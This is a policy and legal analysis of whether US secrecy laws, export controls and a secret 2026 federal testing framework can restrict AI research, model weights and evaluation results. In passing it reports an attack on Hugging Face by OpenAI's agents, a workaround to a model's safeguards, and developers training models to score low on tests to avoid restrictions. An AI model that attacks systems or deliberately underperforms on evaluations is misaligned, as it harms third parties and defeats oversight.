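Congress created the category of Restricted Data in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It covers all data on the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, on the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and on the use of these materials to generate energy, except what the government has declassified. New findings that fit this definition are automatically secret, whether the finder works for the government, a company or a university. The Department of Energy decides what to remove from the category. Congress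 loosened the rules in 1954 so that industry could build nuclear power stations, and the test for declassification became whether publication would pose an "undue risk", according to *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025). The definition doesn't cover methods for training language models, but it could cover a model's weights or test results if they contain atomic weapon designs.

Patent secrecy orders can also restrict private work. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency decides that publication would harm national security, the office withholds the patent and forbids the inventor to disclose the invention. An order lasts a year, but the office can renew it. The inventor can claim compensation. More than 5,000 orders have been in force in recent years. An order could cover a new training algorithm, but only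 if the developer applied for a patent, so it would not affect a company that kept its methods as trade secrets.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers export controls. A company needs a licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's country. The rules exempt published information and fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. Export controls are a weak tool for secrecy because a company can usually free an unclassified method from them by publishing it.

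| Power | Who decides | What triggers it | Algorithm | Weights | Evaluation result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classification | Officials with authority from the president | Government ownership or control, and likely damage to national security | Only if the government pays for or controls the work | Same | Yes, if the government ran the test |
| Restricted Data | Department of Energy | The subject: nuclear weapons and nuclear material | No, unless it concerns that subject | Possibly, if they contain weapon designs | Possibly, if it includes the model's answers |
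| Patent secrecy order | Patent office, on a defence agency's advice | A patent application whose publication would harm national security | Yes, if a developer applies for a patent | Unlikely | No |
| Export controls | Commerce Department | A listed item, or a letter to one company | Possibly, until someone publishes it | Possibly, unless they are open | Only if it contains controlled technology |

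### The Progressive case

Only one court has ruled directly on whether the government can stop a private person from publishing Restricted Data. In 1979 the writer Howard Morland worked out how a hydrogen bomb works by reading public sources and interviewing scientists and Energy Department employees. When *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish his article, the government sued. The government accepted that the underlying science was public, but argued that the article explained "concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, consider this passage important for AI. On the government's argument, a combination of facts can be secret even if each fact is public, and language models are good at combining facts from many public sources.

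In March 1979, Robert Warren, a federal judge in Wisconsin, barred the magazine from publishing the article. He was uneasy about restraining the press, but he reasoned that the right to publish means little if the result is nuclear war. The magazine appealed.

The order held for about six months. In that time a researcher found mistakenly declassified reports on hydrogen bomb design on open shelves in the Los Alamos weapons laboratory's library. Charles Hansen, a programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons, wrote his own account of the bomb in a letter to a senator. The *Press Connection*, a newspaper in Madison, printed the letter on 16 September. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. The appeals court never ruled, so Warren's decision binds no other court.

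The lawsuit had drawn attention to the secret. Few people would have known whether to believe a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, but the government's attempt to suppress it suggested that Morland was largely right. The order also applied only to the magazine and its writer, so anyone else could do the same research. Still, nobody is known to have built a hydrogen bomb from the article, since that would also take nuclear material and a great deal of engineering.

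### Uranium enrichment

The government has had more success keeping a private invention for enriching uranium secret. Enrichment is the hardest step in making many nuclear weapons, and in the 1990s an Australian company, Silex Systems, developed a way to do it with lasers. The Energy Department classified parts of the method as Restricted Data in 2001, and the details have largely stayed out of public view for 25 years. This is the only publicly known case in which the department has used the Atomic Energy Act to classify privately developed technology.

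Silex had reasons to cooperate. It had licensed the method to an American company and needed the US market, and Australia had signed an agreement with the United States to protect the technology. An AI developer that depends on American customers and chips might also cooperate, but one that sells mainly in China would have much less reason to.

Centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, were harder to keep secret. The Austrian engineer Gernot Zippe helped develop an efficient design while a prisoner in the Soviet Union, then reproduced it at the University of Virginia. In 1960 the United States persuaded West Germany and the Netherlands to keep centrifuge research secret, but Zippe had already described his work in an unclassified report. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor of the European enrichment company Urenco, took centrifuge designs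 to Pakistan.

Pakistan then needed years to build a working plant, and had to buy special steel and precision parts abroad. Other governments could watch for those purchases and sometimes block them. A thief who steals a training method and already has a data centre needs to make far fewer unusual purchases.

### Cryptography

Cryptography is a closer comparison to AI than nuclear weapons are, because anyone with a computer can use the results. After American academics published public-key cryptography in the 1970s, the US government tried several ways to limit further work. In 1978 it imposed patent secrecy orders on a cipher by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, and on a voice scrambler by a group of private inventors. It withdrew both orders within months after protests. In 1981 a committee of academics and officials recommended that researchers voluntarily show papers to the NSA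 before publishing them. Some did, but they could ignore the NSA's advice.

The dispute then moved to export controls, because the government treated strong encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle as both a paper and source code, the form of a program that people write and read. He argued that requiring him to get a licence first restrained his speech. A district court agreed in 1996 that source code is speech, and a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled in his favour in 1999, though it did not extend the protection to object code, the version that a computer runs. The full court then withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, so the question never reached the Supreme Court.

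Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course on computing and the law. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. The court sent the case back to the lower court because the rules had changed.

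The controls had already proved easy to avoid. Because they did not cover printed books, supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its source code, took the books to Europe and scanned them. Printing model weights would not be practical. At two characters per byte and 5,000 characters per page, GPT-3's 350 gigabytes would fill about 140 million pages.

### Whether classifying AI research would be constitutional

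Alex Mark of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and Aaron Scher of MIRI examined whether US courts would let the government classify AI research. They conclude that no agency now has that authority. The Supreme Court has ruled that agencies need clear permission from Congress to decide questions of major economic or political importance. The Defense Production Act, which President Biden used as the basis for part of his AI order, is meant to secure supplies for national defence and would be a weak basis for restricting publication.

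Even with a new law, the First Amendment would be an obstacle. A government order that forbids speech before publication is a prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a classified Defense Department study of the Vietnam War. Classification alone did not make publication illegal, and the government had to ask a court to stop it. Mark and Scher take from that case the standard that publication must surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage before a court can block it.

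AI research would rarely meet this standard. In the case over *The Progressive*'s plan to explain the hydrogen bomb, the judge knew what such a bomb could do. Mark and Scher thought in 2025 that AI had not yet been shown to cause comparable destruction, and they found no clear precedent for restraining speech because of a speculative risk. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 gives the government better evidence that AI can cause harm, but it does not show that publishing a particular training method would cause irreparable damage. Someone would still have to use the method to build a model and then misuse the model or lose control of it. The government would have a stronger case against a paper containing a working design for a lethal virus.

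Weights may get less protection than algorithms. Researchers write, discuss and teach training algorithms, usually in Python, which other programmers can read. Weights are instructions to a machine, and there can be trillions of them, too many for people to discuss individually. Mark and Scher therefore compare weights to the object code that the court left unprotected in Bernstein's case. Critics could reply that a language model's sole function is to produce language, so its expressive and functional parts can't be separated. Scientists also study open weights to learn how models work, which makes publishing them look more like sharing research. But if courts accept the distinction between weights and algorithms, the government could restrict the release of a dangerous model far more easily than the publication of a paper explaining how to train it.

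Legal protection also depends on where the research is done. Courts strongly protect academic freedom, and Bernstein developed Snuffle as academic work. Research by a company might count as commercial speech, which gets less protection. A rule that covered companies but exempted universities would be easier to defend in court, but researchers could avoid it by moving their work to a university.

Licensing the release of models would also be easier to defend than a ban on publishing research. Courts accept some licensing schemes that affect speech if the standards are clear, decisions are prompt, applicants can appeal to a judge, and the government must justify any refusal. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups in peaceful skills, such as conflict resolution, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher think a court could apply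 similar reasoning to the release of an open-weight model that helps people make biological weapons.

Either system might be too slow. Ordinary rulemaking can involve up to 90 days of White House review, 30 to 60 days of public comment and up to 90 more days of review. These steps can take about eight months in total, not counting drafting, while most estimates for 2026 put open models four to eight months behind the frontier. A complex rule with 180 days of comment could take a year. Rules about military or foreign affairs can skip the comment stage, and Congress could exempt an AI agency from more of the process. But these exemptions would also give companies and scientists less chance to object to an overly broad rule.

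### When a model learns nuclear secrets

The Atomic Energy Act may already apply to some AI models. Zhang and Henderson, researchers at Princeton University, argue that a model that outputs instructions for building a nuclear weapon could be communicating Restricted Data, even if those instructions derive entirely from public sources. They cite John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a bomb on paper from public information in 1976, and they say the government classified his work.

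Whether a model's weights are Restricted Data may depend on whether the developer can control the model's outputs. If a company keeps the weights private and filters the answers, perhaps only the dangerous answers are Restricted Data. With an open-weight model, users can remove the filters, so the weights may be Restricted Data as soon as training puts the dangerous information into them. The developer could then break the law by releasing the model, and couldn't recall the copies.

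It is a crime to communicate Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States or with reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. Judge Warren inferred that the magazine had such a reason once he was satisfied that the article was dangerous. Zhang and Henderson think a court could infer the same about a developer that releases a model for ordinary purposes, especially if the developer had publicly warned that its models might soon pose nuclear risks. Companies that are candid about danger would then face more legal risk than companies that say nothing. This reasoning probably overstates the risk of conviction, because Warren was deciding whether to delay publication, and a criminal court would demand stronger proof of what the developer knew.

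Evaluators who test models without a security clearance may be unable to tell whether a model's bomb design would work, and if it would, they may have just received Restricted Data. Developers therefore need help from the Energy Department, whose National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models since 2024. Zhang and Henderson say that such informal contacts may suit a few large laboratories, but that smaller developers need a published threshold and a clear way to request a test. They also want evaluators to examine open models that may contain nuclear secrets, and AI systems that could reconstruct such secrets by doing research with software tools.

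The Act could also block state laws on nuclear risks from AI, since federal law may already govern the subject exclusively. If ordinary people can soon use AI to reconstruct nuclear secrets, Zhang and Henderson suggest that governments may need to rely less on restricting information and more on later controls, such as those on nuclear material.

### The June 2026 export order

The US government first used export controls to cut off access to an AI model on 12 June 2026. A letter from the Commerce Department that day barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5, its most capable model, or Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards for public use. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the ban covered foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could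 not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The order followed a report that Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). The letter gave no details of the danger. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the workaround gave users "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused either to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed found only a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models could find them without a workaround.

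It was an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS impose a licence requirement on one company immediately and in confidence. The department has often used such letters to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented. After Bloomberg published the letter, lawyers could see that it relied on a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, and on a law that permits interim controls on emerging technology. The letter did not explain what the military use was, or why the ban also covered citizens of friendly countries.

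A larger legal problem is that using a model over the internet may not be an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a deemed export requires the "release" of technology. A user who queries a model never sees its weights, design or source code, and BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The government could argue that distillation lets users extract the technology from the answers. But the rules do not treat sharing object code with a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it.

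*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that weights would be the easiest part of an AI system to bring under export controls. Because the weights stay on Anthropic's servers, controlling them would affect the company's foreign staff but not its customers, and might exclude researchers needed to fix the problem. Some of a model's answers might also be subject to controls if they contained information necessary to develop a controlled item, such as a hacking tool. The legal basis for controlling general access to a model is the weakest. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members did not think existing law covered it.

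The government lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that on 30 June the government withdrew the licence requirement entirely, including for deemed exports. The order had lasted 18 days. Anthropic said it would start restoring access on 1 July, although some accounts date the return of Fable 5 to 30 June.

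As part of the settlement, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on standards and releases for future models, according to a Reuters report relayed in Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. The order gave officials influence over later releases that no statute had given them. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company, sued on 23 June to challenge the order but dropped the case once access returned. As with *The Progressive* and Bernstein, the dispute ended before a higher court could settle the law.

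The order restricted the use of two models but did not make any research secret, so Anthropic could still have published a paper about how it trained them. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) blames the episode on the lack of a trusted, standard process for evaluating models, which leaves the government with emergency controls and private pressure. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

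Congress and the Commerce Department have not clearly filled the gap. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the control list, but BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026. The replacement regulates remote access, but BIS (2026) describes it as a measure for advanced chips and servers.

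### The case for classifying AI research

Some of the best evidence that scientific secrecy can work comes from before the Atomic Energy Act. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and colleagues began to withhold papers that might help Germany build an atomic bomb. One of these papers showed that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Publishing the American result would have exposed their error, and a history of classification cited by Mark and Scher suggests that it might have changed the German programme significantly.

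An AI training method can be both brief and valuable, and companies protect their methods unevenly. As Aschenbrenner argued, companies have reason to avoid security measures that slow their research. A law could impose the same burden on all of them. It could also add criminal penalties and government help against foreign spies, neither of which employment contracts can provide.

Mark and Scher see classification as a complement to licensing. A government that stops a company from releasing a dangerous model gains little if anyone can read how to build the same model. They consider both policies sound ways to keep dangerous AI from malicious users and rival states, but they do not say that either should be a priority.

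The earlier formula for catching up can be used to estimate roughly how much delay successful classification could cause. Suppose an actor can afford a hundredth of the compute that a capability needs, and hardware improves by 1.3× a year. If secrecy cut the actor's rate of algorithmic progress from 6× a year to 3×, the wait would grow from 2.2 years to 3.4. The extra 14 months could be very useful for preparing defences, but the estimate holds only if outsiders replace few of the missing methods with discoveries of their own.

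### The case against

Scarce materials reinforced nuclear secrecy. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment needed only public information to design a weapon, but a design is useless without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and producing those takes large plants that inspectors and spies can look for. AI has no equivalent material. Advanced chips come closest, but companies around the world already own large numbers of them, and algorithmic progress keeps reducing the number needed for a given capability. Mark and Scher concede that the barriers to AI development are much lower, and that people can share AI research and start their own projects on personal computers.

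The government employed or paid most of the people who knew how to build nuclear weapons. Knowledge of frontier AI belongs to private companies and is spread among thousands of their staff, many of them foreign nationals who could not normally get a security clearance. A classification regime would have to remove these people from sensitive work or make exceptions for them. Those it removed would take what they know to their next job, perhaps in another country.

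US secrecy law has little force over work abroad. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish weights and describe many of their methods, and they could independently discover something the United States had classified. Information is not automatically declassified when someone else publishes it, so people with American clearances might be unable to discuss a method that researchers elsewhere were already using. The encryption controls of the 1990s caused a similar problem by restricting American software while foreign developers could write their own.

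Prosecuting a leak can expose the secret further, because a public trial may require the government to confirm what was true or reveal more. This is one reason prosecutors often avoid leak cases. Mark and Scher also cite Jack Teixeira, an air national guardsman who shared secret documents about the war in Ukraine in an online chat group. The FBI arrested him in 2023, after the documents had circulated widely.

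Classification could do serious harm to science because AI methods have so many uses. The design of a hydrogen bomb has few other uses, whereas the same training method may improve a translation service, a medical model and a hacking tool. Officials would have to classify a great deal of ordinary research or predict which results will prove dangerous. Scientists without clearance could not check classified methods for safety problems. Even the 1954 Act says that the free exchange of ideas and criticism is essential to scientific progress.

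These objections are strongest against classifying training methods and weaker against classifying a specific dangerous output, such as a viral design or a working attack on widely used encryption. Few people would have such an output, keeping it secret would hinder research less, and a court could see how publishing it would lead to harm. Officials may already be able to classify such details when they appear in the government's own tests, including any done under its unpublished framework for testing frontier models. A narrow law could extend classification to the same details in a company's files, though it would have to meet the constitutional standard for a prior restraint.

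### An international agreement

Some proponents of restrictions want states to agree on them jointly because research continues abroad. Barnett's proposed halt to frontier development, for example, would restrict some research as well as large training runs. MIRI researchers including Barnett and Scher have also drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban research that advances towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) or makes the agreement harder to verify.

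The United States proposed something similar for nuclear weapons in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have had the exclusive right to do research on atomic explosives. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. An AI agreement would face the same difficulty if the leading country insisted on keeping its most capable models while others stopped trying to match them.

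Later agreements mostly avoided banning research. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits states from developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but does not mention research. Weapons research is often hard to distinguish from defensive or medical work. The convention also has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme after joining. AI research would be at least as hard to inspect, because a small experiment looks like any other computing job. Inspectors would be more likely to notice a large training run, because it needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity.

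A treaty would not remove the First Amendment problem either. The Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that an international agreement can't give the US government powers that the Constitution forbids. The United States could therefore join an agreement and enforce its limits on chips and training runs, but still lose in court if it tried to stop an American scientist from publishing an algorithm.

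## The unpublished US framework for testing frontier models

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department used export controls to cut off access to Anthropic's models. The order asks developers to let federal agencies examine their most capable models before release. The agencies finished the detailed rules by August and have refused to publish them.

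### What the order provides

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to do two things, in consultation with several other officials.

One task was to develop a classified benchmarking process, a set of secret tests of how well a model can carry out advanced cyber operations. The agencies also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". They may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order then leaves "such a determination" to the director of the NSA. This phrase probably refers to the decision about which models are covered, but the *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office reads it as control over who sees the results.

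The other task was to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The public gets the model after the partners do, and the order sets no limit on the time between the two releases.

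An earlier draft had a 90-day window, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Trump abandoned a planned signing in May because he did not want to slow innovation. A full 30 days would add about a month to the four to eight months that usually pass before an open-weight model matches a closed one, but only the government could use that extra month to prepare.

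The definition of a covered model depends entirely on cyber ability. A model that could help someone redesign a biological virus but was poor at hacking would not be covered. The agencies could still look for other dangers once they had access, but the order doesn't call for this.

The order also says it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. A developer can legally decline to take part, or release its model after 30 days whatever the test results. It might not dare to do either, however, because the June export order showed what else the government could do. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), by an AI policy consultant, suggests that laboratories cooperated over the summer because they expected resisting to be worse for them.

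### The older testing agreements

CAISI was already testing unreleased models under separate agreements. In August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. Later that year, it and its British counterpart published joint findings on a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1. TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale* reports that the government has since sought to widen this cooperation so that CAISI can examine unreleased models with their safeguards reduced or removed. When a model refuses a request, testers learn little about what it could do for someone who bypasses its safeguards.

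The Biden administration had routed frontier-model testing through NIST, CAISI's parent body, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes. The 2026 order names NIST's director only as an official to consult and doesn't mention CAISI. It also doesn't cancel the agreements, so a developer may now deal with both CAISI and the agencies named in the order. It isn't publicly known whether CAISI runs some of the new tests or only advises on them.

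On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI, and other accounts of the order's aftermath say officials told it to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the White House to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and keep publishing where possible. He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models help American businesses avoid unsafe products. CAISI has since published results on two other Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so the instruction either did not cover foreign models or did not last.

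### What is known about the process

The order and scattered reports answer a few questions about how a review works.

| Question | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Which models are covered? | Those above a level of cyber ability | The level, and how the agencies measure it |
| Who tests? | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA designed the process | Which agency tests a given model, and with what staff |
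| How long does it take? | Up to 30 days | When the period starts, and whether officials can extend it |
| What happens to the results? | Agencies may share them with developers and researchers | The results, and any consequences of a bad one |
| Who gets early access? | About 100 organisations by August | Most of their names, and the criteria |
| What is the legal basis? | The order says it creates no licensing requirement | The government's legal reasoning |

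The framework apparently applies only to the best American models. Semafor cites a Politico report, based on people familiar with the plan, that the framework would exempt lower-cost software. If that is right, a cheap model that matches last year's best models might never be reviewed, although it could spread a dangerous ability much more widely than an expensive one.

Neither the government nor a developer has to release the results of a review or say whether one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that the company had submitted Astra and called the process "productive". Customers can't tell from his statement which dangers the agencies tested for, or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

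### The dispute over publication

On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was finished but would not say what was in it. The framework itself was not classified, though its tests and thresholds were. The official said of unclassified material, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft.

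The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights organisation, wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework. Tim Harper, who works there, told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law.

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation that opposes the concentration of executive power, asked four agencies for the framework's text, the participants' names, the terms they had accepted and the framework's legal authority. It made the request under the Freedom of Information Act, which requires federal agencies to release requested records unless an exemption applies. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that the White House launched in July to collect reports of software flaws and coordinate repairs. The group received nothing and sued on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) says it wants only the unclassified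 procedures around the classified tests and thresholds.

The Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president, released the first records within two weeks, 132 pages with nearly all the text blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, could learn little from them except that the office's director and the government's chief technology officer had taken part in the discussions.

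On 15 September the two sides agreed on a narrower list of records. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government then declined to produce the key documents despite this agreement. Its letter of 30 October, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes in detail, covers all four agencies and withholds 30 records, 60 pages in total. A list of this kind, called a Vaughn index, must describe each withheld record and give the reason, so it reveals a little about what the government is keeping back:

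- The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government cites exemptions for national security, for information that another law protects and for internal deliberations.
- For the legal authority, the government points to a seven-page draft of an executive order from 24 May, which includes discussion with the Justice Department's lawyers.
- The other 28 records, dated 25 June to 17 September, are emails and one letter telling AI laboratories which trusted partners the government had cleared. The government says it drew the names from confidential customer lists.

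The last item suggests that developers propose partners from their own customers and officials approve them. An organisation that isn't already a customer may therefore have no way to become a partner. This could exclude the independent programmers who maintain much of the software that attackers target.

The national security exemption covers only properly classified information, which is hard to reconcile with what the official said in August. Officials may have classified the framework later, part of it may have been classified all along, or the August statement may have been wrong. Under the 2009 order on classification, officials can classify a document after someone requests it, but only if a senior official is personally involved. The government also says it can't separate out any part for release, although the published order already gives the framework's purpose and its 30-day limit.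 A judge could settle this by reading the seven pages in private. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions by 6 November.

On 4 October Trump announced another body that could change the process, a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. The force has told laboratories to report incidents, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. If the clock started in mid-October, it would end in mid-February 2027. On 5 November the Justice Department created its own task force to work with Clayton, but Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes its job as protecting American AI from foreign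 states, criminals and fraud. Neither body has announced that it will publish the testing framework.

Congress could require more openness. De Mooy discusses the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would mandate transparency, independent audits and security tests, and the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about serious incidents. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks that after the November elections an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But Trump opposes binding AI regulation, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Mandatory incident reports to Congress may have that much support. Lawmakers would learn from them when something had gone wrong, but not how the government had tested the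 model.

### Whether the secrecy is justified

The White House argues that parts of the process must stay secret because national security tests can contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. This is true of some tests. If the NSA tested a model using an unpatched flaw in common software, publishing the test would give the flaw to attackers. Even a list of targets could show a foreign government which systems the NSA knows how to enter, or which kinds of attack it can't yet detect.

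Developers can also train a model to do well on a published test, as Epoch AI suspects makers of open-weight models do. They could instead train it to do badly if a high score would lead to restrictions.

A column in Semafor defends the secrecy on different grounds. It argues that the government has little to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe and private researchers know more about the subject. On this view, the framework mainly gives the government a head start on new hacking abilities, for attack as well as defence, and the government would want to keep that private anyway. But that purpose makes the reviews less useful as reassurance, because an agency that wants to use a model's abilities has different priorities from one that only wants to know whether the public would be safe.

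Outsiders can't judge whether the tests are any good. Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* points out that an evaluation is meant to provide a second opinion on a developer's claims, which is worth little if nobody knows the criteria or who applied them. After an accident, people couldn't tell whether the agencies had tested for the problem and missed it, never looked for it, or found it and let the release go ahead. Protect Democracy contrasts this secrecy with the response to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI and outside evaluators published long accounts of the attack within about six weeks, but evaluators still can't find out whether the government tests for the same kind of failure.

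In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) argues that safety benchmarks should be public and interpretable. He has experience of government testing from setting up CAISI, but he also runs a company, Axiomatic AI, and calls for more formal checking of AI systems.

Outsiders also cannot check whether officials treat companies equally. Officials could give a favoured company a quick review, delay its competitor or refuse a customer access for political reasons. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, says the administration has already retaliated against AI companies that limited how the government could use their technology. There is no public evidence of favouritism in the reviews themselves, but the secrecy would conceal any that occurred.

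The arguments for secrecy are much stronger for the tests than for the framework. Developers are the ones who might game a test, and three have read a draft of the rules. A seven-page description of deadlines and responsibilities is also unlikely to reveal how the NSA breaks into computers. There is a stronger case for withholding the names of trusted partners, since a published list would show thieves which organisations have access to an unreleased model. The government could still publish the selection criteria and the number of partners, and let an inspector general check the names for favouritism.

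### Public thresholds with secret tests

De Mooy proposes that the government publish the level of ability that triggers a review and keep the tests classified. Export controls have worked this way for decades. They list technical limits that a company can compare with its own product, while officials keep their assessment methods secret.

One published limit for encryption is a key length of 56 bits. In October 2023, BIS introduced a measure for AI chips that multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each value it processes, with a limit of 4,800. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit values, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992, so an exporter could work out that the chip was covered without asking anyone.

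A published limit also shows companies how to stay below it. The previous year's chip rule was based partly on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia reduced that speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the result, the A800, in China until BIS changed the rule. An AI developer might likewise stop training just short of a limit.

The comparison with chips is weaker in another respect, because a developer can't know a model's abilities in advance. Training compute is the closest equivalent to a chip specification. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would use a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and the EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵. But if algorithmic progress makes training 3× more efficient each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take only 10²⁵ in about two years, or in 15 months at 6× a year. Further training can also add a dangerous ability with very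 little compute. De Mooy would therefore use compute only to decide which models need a closer look, and would add tests for dangerous abilities and checks for later changes to the model.

The government could also describe in words the ability that would trigger a review, such as completing, without help, a network attack that would take an expert 20 hours. Developers could build exercises of similar difficulty to estimate whether their model would be reviewed, while the networks and vulnerabilities used in the official test stayed secret. A foreign government would learn roughly what level of ability worries the United States, but not how to reach it.

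De Mooy wants the procedure to be public too. Reviews would have a maximum length, after which the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power. Developers would get written reasons and a right of appeal, and the public would get yearly figures on how many models the agencies had reviewed, how long the reviews took and what the agencies decided. A fixed deadline could force a decision before testers understood a difficult model, but the framework is voluntary, so developers can already release a model when the review period ends. The deadline would mainly stop officials from extending a review through informal pressure.

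The UK's AI Security Institute shows that a government can publish a good deal about secret tests. It names the models it has tested for hacking, gives their results and describes how hard the tasks are, including the 32-step attack on a simulated company network. In 2024 it said it would keep details of its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the tests. It also said it would publish only selected results, leaving out commercial secrets and sensitive security information. That May it published results for five models, identified only by colours.

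The institute therefore also decides what the public sees, and readers can't know how much it has left out. Outsiders can still use its published results to compare models and dispute its conclusions, which they can't do with the American reviews. The institute may find it easier to publish because it is not a regulator and doesn't declare models safe. The American agencies help decide who gets early access to a model, so a published result could lead a developer or a rejected customer to challenge their decision.

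## What developers must disclose, and what they may withhold

The federal testing framework is voluntary, and the public can't read it. The binding disclosure duties come from three US states and the European Union. Their laws require developers to describe how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents, but none requires a developer to tell the public when it first finds a dangerous capability.

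### Four sets of rules

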